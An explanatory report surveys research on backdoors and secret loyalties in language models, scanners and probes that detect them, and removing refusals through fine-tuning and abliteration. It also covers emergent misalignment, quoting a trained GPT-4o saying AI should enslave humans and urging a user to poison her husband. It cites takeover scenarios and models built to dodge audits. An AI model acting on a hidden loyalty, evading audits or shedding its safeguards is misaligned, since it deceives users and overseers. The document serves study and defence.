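### Finding and removing a backdoor

Since then, researchers have made more progress on finding backdoors than on proving that a model has none. In February 2026 Microsoft released a scanner that searches a model for likely triggers without knowing them in advance. It relies on three common features of backdoored models. A trigger tends to dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. The models often memorise the poisoned examples and can leak them. Imperfect versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact one.

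Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would still pass 13 in a row about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose planted behaviour was to write insecure code, which can take many forms.

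An attacker might avoid these regularities. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor. But in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, near matches to the trigger had no effect, and in *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training made backdoors respond more precisely to their triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that attackers could deliberately train for this precision.

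A backdoor's trigger can be a way of writing rather than a specific phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would reveal a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor.

Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity while it runs, using a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to recognise a pattern in that activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that scored above 99% at recognising when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, even when trained on general examples that didn't contain the trigger. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random bad case above a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%. The paper adds that the probes may fail on other models, or on a backdoor trained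 to evade them.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. A second network broke the models' internal activity into simpler features, which separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Turning off some features suppressed the switch, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so finding them is not always enough to disable the backdoor.

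*Compositional Threat Analysis* points to a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. This training made backdoors easier to remove from the models tested, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. It improves on the methods that failed in 2024, but it may not work on other backdoors.

Edits to a few neurons are easier to find if the defender can compare the model with its original weights. Normal fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while Microsoft's planted neurons stood out as large changes in a few places. Advanced AI agents could spot the edits when the researchers told them to look. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, cautioned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Comparing weights also doesn't help if the original model was already poisoned.

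### Secret loyalties

A backdoor makes a model behave in a particular way when it meets a particular cue. A secret loyalty is a planted disposition to covertly advance one party's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that party the principal and suggest it could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how wide a range of situations activates them and how freely the model chooses what to do. A fixed backdoor is at the low end of both scales.

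Banerjee and Aarne compare secret loyalties with simpler attacks. Sabotage makes a model less capable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests would probably reveal it. Testers can find a constant political bias by asking enough political questions. A backdoor can stay hidden throughout testing, but somebody has to supply the trigger. A model with a general loyalty would need no trigger, because it would judge for itself when it could help the person or group it secretly serves and when to behave normally.

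The attacker might use the same kind of poisoned data in each case. Banerjee and Aarne argue that the cases differ mainly in the model's own ability to plan and conceal. In June 2026 they judged that models did not yet have enough intelligence, agency or awareness of their situation to scheme for someone in this way, but might soon.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained what they describe as the first models with narrow secret loyalties. They fine-tuned three open-weight Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, for example through political violence, if this would help one particular politician. Otherwise the models were meant to behave like ordinary assistants.

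All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the trigger conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the relevant views, and at most 1% of those involving a different politician. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without examples of when to refuse showed it in 22% of conversations where the user lacked the views and 19% of those with the wrong politician. An outsider who plants web text could hardly control so closely when a behaviour appears.

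The researchers then tried to expose the loyalty by questioning the models, a method called black-box auditing. Five techniques found nothing in any model when the auditor didn't know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of situation activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model. The researchers tried each technique only 30 times per model at each level of auditor knowledge, so a longer audit might do better.

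This loyalty was also harder to plant than a backdoor. A fixed trigger worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, but the training set for the loyalty had about 60,000 conversations, including some that taught the models when not to act.

As far as is publicly known, all models with broader loyalties are harmless. In *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, ShayanShamsi released small research models that promote a brand or the film *Shrek* whenever a relevant subject comes up. These models choose their own words but have little power to act.

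| Attack | What the model does | What might reveal it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Works worse or costs more to run | Performance tests and training records | At least one reported case of an insider disrupting training |
| Fixed backdoor | Misbehaves when a cue appears | Scanners, probes, or comparison with the original weights | Many experiments, including Microsoft's |
| Narrow loyalty | Favours one party in certain situations | Checking the training data | Lamerton and Roger's models |
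| General loyalty | Looks for ways to help one party | No proven method | Harmless preferences in small models; the rest is conjecture |

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model.

Kwon and colleagues mention a released model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a leading model can give one person's views special weight. But under Forethought's definition, this counts as a loyalty only if someone caused it intentionally, and the behaviour alone doesn't establish that.

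*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes some of the worst scenarios, proposed by Davidson (2026), in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research, pass their loyalty on to their successors and eventually seize power for their principal. Nobody has shown a system with a planted loyalty doing any of this. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do.

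### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers and that insiders are moderately likely ones. They single out executives, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access as a business need. Junior researchers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention.

They don't consider ordinary criminals likely attackers, because the work seems too difficult for the money it would bring. That argument is plausible for the most advanced models, which they were writing about. It is much weaker for open-weight models that anyone can alter for $100, especially when the altered agent may handle the same credentials that thieves already steal with malware.

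### Guarding the training process

Vetting the training data has some experimental support. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial model rate samples of their training data for suspicious content. It identified poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although a larger share of its warnings were false at that level. The poisoned conversations were relatively easy to recognise because they openly encouraged extreme acts.

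Subtler poisoning can defeat such checks. Banerjee and Aarne cite *Phantom Transfer*, in which a model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. They also cite experiments in which the training data contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. They know of no technique that detects either kind of poisoning. They suggest planting known bad examples that a filter should catch, to check that it is at least still working.

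A record of where each piece of data came from, known as its provenance, lets investigators trace a problem back to its source and find other models trained on the same material. It should include which model wrote any synthetic text, because a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated text written by another model built on the same base. However, Banerjee and Aarne expect that a complete record, with the full state of training saved at every step, would create a serious storage problem.

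Signed checkpoints protect against someone swapping the weights. The developer calculates a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight changes, and signs it cryptographically. Anyone who receives the model can recalculate the hash and compare it with the signed one. This works well for a finished model, but the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

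A signature also can't show that the signed file is harmless. In June 2026 attackers hijacked the system that publishes some of Red Hat's software and used it to release malicious versions of 32 packages. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, these carried signatures meant to verify their origin. A malicious model could carry such a signature too if an attacker controlled the system that signs it or poisoned the weights before signing.

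Security specialists disagree about how much records and signatures can achieve. Semgrep says that analysts can often work out what ordinary software will do, but that nobody can fully do this from a model's weights, and it calls for independent auditors. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the real risk is unauthorised change, which a verified history, reproducible training and tamper-evident files can address. That reply is convincing when someone alters an honest developer's model on its way to the user, but less so when the attacker works for the developer, unless outsiders can repeat the training and get the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that repeating the training does not normally produce identical results.

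One recommended safeguard against insiders is to require more than one person's approval to change training data, alter a filter or release a model. The same rule could cover the system prompt, which an insider can change without touching the weights. Shared approval slows work down, and it offers little protection if the chief executive can waive it. Different teams could also build different filters, so that few people know how to get past all of them, but dividing up knowledge this way may produce worse filters. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well either safeguard works inside an AI company. The case for them rests mostly on experience elsewhere, including the frauds at Enron and Theranos, where leaders faced too few checks.

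Automated monitors need the same protection as the models they watch, because an insider with access to both could corrupt both. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier designed to block harmful requests and answers.

Inspecting a model's internals has better evidence behind it, but most of that evidence comes from exercises in which someone planted a problem for others to find. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier exercise at Anthropic in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. Anthropic later used methods from the exercise to audit models it was preparing to release.

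Because an inspection can miss something, Microsoft also advises companies to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in isolation, restrict their outgoing network traffic, and require a person to approve high-impact actions. These limits can contain an agent that tries to run a stranger's program. They offer less protection against a model that gives slightly biased advice, because a person reviewing a single answer may see nothing wrong with it.

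## Removing a model's refusals

People who remove a model's refusals want it to answer whatever they ask. Many of them publish the modified model under a name that makes the change clear, whereas someone who plants a backdoor wants the model to look normal.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less work than training it to refuse. A developer may use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training, but in 2023 researchers undid most of its effect with ten examples. This is mainly because refusing is a small part of what a model does. Safety training leaves the knowledge from pretraining largely intact, and the model already answers nearly every other request helpfully, so an attacker doesn't have to teach it anything difficult.

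A model whose refusals have been removed can often still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found separate internal signals for recognising harm and for refusing. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal but left the harm signal in place. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar separation after training on harmless data.

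### Retraining a model to comply

The older way to remove refusals is to fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and on a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning.

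| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 harmless-looking | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| A public set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used a different system prompt with each kind of data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on ten examples adjusted its weights only five times. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had learned to comply in general, not just with the ten requests they were trained on. Qi and colleagues concluded that the safety training of the time made "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

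The method also worked on a much larger model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) modified a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the modified one refused 5. The modified model also answered most requests in a copyright category that the training examples hadn't covered. The researchers withheld the modified weights, the training data and the exact method.

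They had left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and from the 8-billion-parameter version in one minute. It estimates that the same job took hundreds of hours of computing in 2022. An attacker can distribute the additional weights as a file of less than 100 megabytes, which other people can attach to their own copies of the model without repeating the training.

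Developers have since tried to make safety training harder to undo, so far with limited success. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reported that a few dozen training examples could undo even fine-tuning methods designed to resist tampering, within minutes. According to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a team led by the university with the non-profit research group FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could get past every model's safeguards by modifying the model.

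### Abliteration

Abliteration suppresses a model's refusals by editing its weights, without further training or examples of harmful answers. The method comes from research into how models represent refusal internally. Its name combines "ablation" and "obliteration".

While a model processes a request, its activity at any point is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers treat this list as a position in a space with one dimension per number. They have found that many concepts, such as whether a text is positive or negative, correspond to directions in that space. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models from five model families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

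When the researchers erased this direction from a model's activity, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. One model refused to describe the benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Together, these results are strong evidence that the direction helps cause refusals and doesn't merely accompany them. Editing the model's weights can produce the same effect as erasing the direction, and that change lasts.

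The edited models still refused some requests. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the attack success rate was between 78% and 84% for three of Alibaba's Qwen models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it was 4.4% with Meta's default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 62.9% without it. Written rules can therefore sometimes restrain an edited model, but they don't help much if the model is open-weight, because whoever runs it can delete the system prompt.

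Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information, or the model's inability to do the task. Each set had its own direction. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

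Even so, strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Erasing the safety direction nearly eliminated both safety refusals and mistaken refusals of harmless requests, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. An edit based on all 11 sets suppressed refusals much more broadly. A single direction therefore does not fully explain how models refuse, though the explanation is accurate enough for someone who wants to stop them refusing.

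### What fine-tuning services can check

Customers of a hosted model can't edit its weights, so they can't abliterate it. But many providers will train a private version of the model on examples a customer uploads, then host it. The provider can inspect the data, add safety examples of its own, test the finished model and monitor how people use it. Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in the data screening, the added safety examples and the final testing.

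In one test in 2023, OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data let through all 100 openly harmful examples. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17 of the 100 requests and 21 of the answers, and two other tools did about as badly. But GPT-4 gave all 100 examples the highest harmfulness score, which means much better screening was already possible.

The ten examples taught the model to put obedience first. They contained no toxic content, and none of the screening tools tested, including GPT-4, flagged them. The damage came from the general lesson the model drew from the examples, so a filter that looks for dangerous content in each one will miss it.

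Training on ordinary data can weaken refusals too, even when the customer means no harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns the new task, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that removing harmful examples from the training data of models that interpret images only partly restored their safety. An attacker could therefore search for the harmless datasets that weaken safety the most, and a provider could hardly ban all such data without turning away honest customers.

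Adding safety examples to the training data helps more than screening alone. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones, the share of highly harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Mixing ten safety examples with the ten harmless-looking ones reduced the share from 87.3% to 13.0%. Both shares were still far higher than the original model's.

A test of the finished model can miss the problem if the customer has planted a backdoor. In one experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo gave highly harmful answers to 4.2% of the test requests, a rate that a provider might accept. When the backdoor's trigger was added to the requests, the model gave highly harmful answers to 63.3% of them.

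Newer defences change the training itself. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compare two adjustments to the weights at every step: *u*, which the customer's data calls for, and *s*, which would keep the model's answers to harmful requests safe. If the two point in conflicting directions (*u*·*s* < 0), the method replaces *u* with

*u* − (*u*·*s* / |*s*|²) *s*

This removes the part of *u* that works against safety and keeps the rest, so the model can still learn the customer's task. The method then adds the safety adjustment.

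The researchers tested this on customer data with different shares of harmful examples. When a quarter of the data was harmful, a model trained without a defence gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful requests. Mixing in safety examples reduced this to 37.5%, and the new method reduced it to 4.2%. Average accuracy on the customer's task fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. The tests used only small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) and openly harmful examples. Disguised examples might conflict less clearly with the safety adjustment.

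In 2025, commercial fine-tuning services still let some harmful training data through. For *Illusory Safety* (2025), researchers at FAR.AI fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on harmful questions and answers, although all three services restricted what customers could use as training data. Each was the strongest model its company then let customers fine-tune. The companies may have tightened their checks since.

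Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses such results to argue that restricting open-weight models would not fix the underlying weakness, because hosted models have it too. That is true, but the provider of a hosted model has options that the publisher of an open-weight model lacks. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the provider can detect a harmful version and withdraw it. The provider's filters also stay in place after fine-tuning.

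### The trade in stripped models

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of making it. According to the forum post *What does abliteration actually cost*, such models have been on Hugging Face since at least 2023. That year, Eric Hartford released a model fine-tuned on data with the refusals deleted.

Abliteration made uncensored models much more common. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 in July, including models with tags such as "uncensored". Many uncensored models probably lack such tags. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced how models and datasets on sites like Hugging Face derive from one another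 and identified over 11,000 uncensored models.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a software developer, wrote a widely used tool for removing a model's refusals. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), he told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A Financial Times reporter used the tool to do the same to Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without special hardware, the law firm Akerman noted in an alert to companies. Download counts don't show how many people use these models, because one person or automated system may download the same model many times.

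Hugging Face's rules cover some of this material. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and on content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without refusals will write malicious code on request, but many ordinary models might too, and its maker may not have designed it for that purpose. ConductAtlas also describes a duty on uploaders to reduce certain risks beforehand, such as others using their content to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Uploading a model with every refusal removed arguably increases those risks.

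Enforcement seems inconsistent. Stokel-Walker reported that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The modified version's name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another abliterated version of GLM-5.3 by the same uploader was still on the site in November, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders were still openly offering models for offensive hacking, so the name doesn't seem to explain the different treatment. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest. Anyone can report a model, and according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a report opens a public discussion.

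The company Abliteration sells access to models with their refusals removed. It hosts the models itself, so customers don't need their own hardware. At the end of August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3. SUN MEDIA's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, lists the intended uses as offensive hacking, red teaming and testing AI agents. The company still blocks text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, and the model can't make images or video.

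The company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderation teams, AI researchers and defence contractors as customers. Under the slogan "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned.", the company offers them software for setting their own rules and auditing what their staff do. These controls help an employer supervise its staff, but do little to stop a customer who intends harm, since the customer sets the rules. The company also promises not to retain data by default, which protects confidential work but probably makes misuse harder to investigate.

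### Security testing and over-refusal

The makers of these models argue that a model without refusals is a general tool and that its users are responsible for what they do with it. "It turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann told Stokel-Walker, and he calls the safety training that his tool removes "censorship". The strongest practical argument for removing refusals is security testing. A company that wants to know whether criminals could break into its systems needs someone to try, and a model trained to refuse requests for attack code may refuse the tester too.

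Hugging Face itself had this problem in July 2026, when AI agents attacked its systems. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that American models' safeguards hampered the defence, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. In The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called the incident a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need answers that a cautious model won't give, but they could get them from a model that refuses fewer security questions and still refuses to help with biological weapons or child abuse.

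The findings of Joad and colleagues suggest that abliteration is too crude for this. Erasing the safety direction fixed the mistaken refusals that users complain about, but only by suppressing justified refusals too. A security team that abliterates a model to get help with testing also makes it more willing to help with every other kind of harm.

Critics mostly worry about how easily people can now get these models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the supply on Hugging Face was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but saw mass distribution as a different matter. This seems right, because a takedown won't stop a skilled attacker but may discourage someone who can download a file and wouldn't know how to modify a model.

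Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected to Abliteration's launch because American companies were selling dangerous abilities without regulation. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and AI podcast host, expected a grey market in which companies buy jailbroken models. Shortly before the 9/11 anniversary in September, NCITE (2026), a US counterterrorism research centre, let members of Congress try unrestricted models.

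Andrew Arditi, whose research was the basis for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about whether the site should allow such models.

### What removal does not add

Abliteration can't add knowledge to a model, and fine-tuning can add only what the attacker already knows and puts in the examples. Ten examples can't contain much. The danger of a model whose refusals have been removed therefore depends mainly on what the original could do, and it grows as open-weight models improve. In Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, removing the safety restrictions made the model comply with every harmful request.

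Removal can also make a model worse. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* warns that abliteration is less predictable on the largest models and often degrades their performance. However, the Llama 2 model that Lermen and colleagues modified scored slightly higher than the original on two general tests (63% against 62%, and 83% against 82%). A model without its refusals may behave quite differently from the original, so tests of one are an unreliable guide to the other.

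Some refusals are useful even to an attacker, because they accurately warn that the model lacks information or can't do the task. The broadest edit that Joad and colleagues tried suppressed these refusals too. A model edited this way may well invent an answer instead, and a user without expertise in the subject might not notice.

Removing a model's refusals does not in itself give it harmful aims. An abliterated model will generally still help with homework or write a polite email, and it won't volunteer bomb instructions in response to a harmless request. Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area is less predictable, because it can also make the model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

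## How narrow bad training changes wider behaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, in work they posted in February 2025 and published in Nature in January 2026. They wanted to know whether a model could describe habits it had picked up in fine-tuning. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, they trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests, each followed by code with a security flaw. The examples did not label the code as unsafe.

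The trained GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. When asked to rate itself out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its alignment with human values 40, and the alignment score made the researchers curious. It refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but some of its answers to harmless questions, such as what it would wish for, were malicious. It said AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of their husband should poison him. Its answers were clearly misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never answered like this.

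Removing a model's refusals has a different effect from training it on insecure code. Betley and colleagues found that the model trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than a model fine-tuned to stop refusing. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that their misaligned models gave harmful answers to benign questions but did not show a strong effect on a standard test of harmful requests.

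### The same code, requested for teaching

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned in the original tests.

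The flawed code was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference by itself, but the apparent intent behind it changed. A programmer who gives flawed code to an unsuspecting customer is careless or malicious, while one who gives it to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. This explanation requires only that GPT-4o learned from what the whole exchange implied about the writer, not that the model intended anything itself.

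Later work has made the results of this control less clear. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% when they framed the questions as classroom material. With the same framing, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the insecure-code and teaching datasets. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the original difference did not reappear. A stated good purpose seems to limit the spread of misalignment in some models, but not reliably.

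### A character the model already knew

The leading explanation is that narrow bad training strengthens a persona, a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a version of it in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text by many different people and fictional characters, a model has to represent what each of them would probably write next. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. To work out the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, because training on the example makes the assistant more like that character. People who slip flaws into other people's code are more likely than most to be malicious in other ways, so training the assistant to do this strengthens those other traits too.

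The main evidence comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and each dataset made the model broadly misaligned. They then broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler features, picked out 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training, and strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's behaviour changed.

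Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the badly trained versions. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

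The researchers also produced the effect in a reasoning model using reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written example, which suggests the model already had most of what it needed to behave this way. Some of the models trained this way mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the normal version, so the effect isn't just a loss of safety training.

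Other groups have since found similar structures in open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening single features in four models. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity before the bad training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

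Nadaf found a persona structure in the Qwen model before any bad training. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the model without fine-tuning raised that share to as much as 45.4%. This is good evidence that the structure matters. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could teach that habit without causing wider misalignment.

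### How easily good training reverses it

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reversed most of the change by further training the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. After about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5%. But some other kinds of misbehaviour stayed above their original level, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

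Rao and colleagues doubt that recovery is always so quick. They trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and sensible financial advice, and at first 40 sensible examples seemed to reverse the effect of the risky ones. But the sensible answers were much longer, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. This shows that a superficial feature of the good examples can make a repair look better than it is. It doesn't refute OpenAI's earlier result, which came from a different model and different data.

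Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then answered ordinary questions almost perfectly. When the questions looked like coding tasks, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

### Rival explanations

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, argue that misalignment comes from training a model to say things it does not believe. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more wrong the answers were, the more misaligned the model became. In mathematics, the misalignment rate rose from 4% to over 60%. After training, the model gave wrong answers to open questions, but in multiple-choice tests it still assigned the true answer a higher probability.

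The researchers then taught the model false facts about current events, one at a time. Some of the training data told a coherent story in which the fact was true, and some just had the model assert it. Training on the story made the model believe the fact more deeply than training on the assertions did, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

This could be a special case of the persona account, since someone who keeps saying things they don't believe is a liar, and dishonesty was among the traits that rose most. It fits less well with an OpenAI result in which training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. However, OpenAI's scoring left out absurd answers, which were more common after training on obviously wrong advice.

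Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Villegas-Suarez and colleagues summarise, offer a simpler explanation for the spread, which is that a model learns to be bad in general more easily than it learns to be bad in only one area. This is compatible with the persona explanation, because a ready-made bad character would be easy to learn.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that bad training also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers within a single role also became less consistent. Some of this damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind, since training on secure code also increased extreme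 ratings, but insecure code made it worse.

### The newest replications

The effect appears in many models, though its size varies greatly. Costa and Vicente repeated the insecure-code experiment on four large models and used GPT-4o to score the alignment of the models' answers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
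| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran a broader test in November, with eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. If a model showed a behaviour at rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, they scored the change as

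(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

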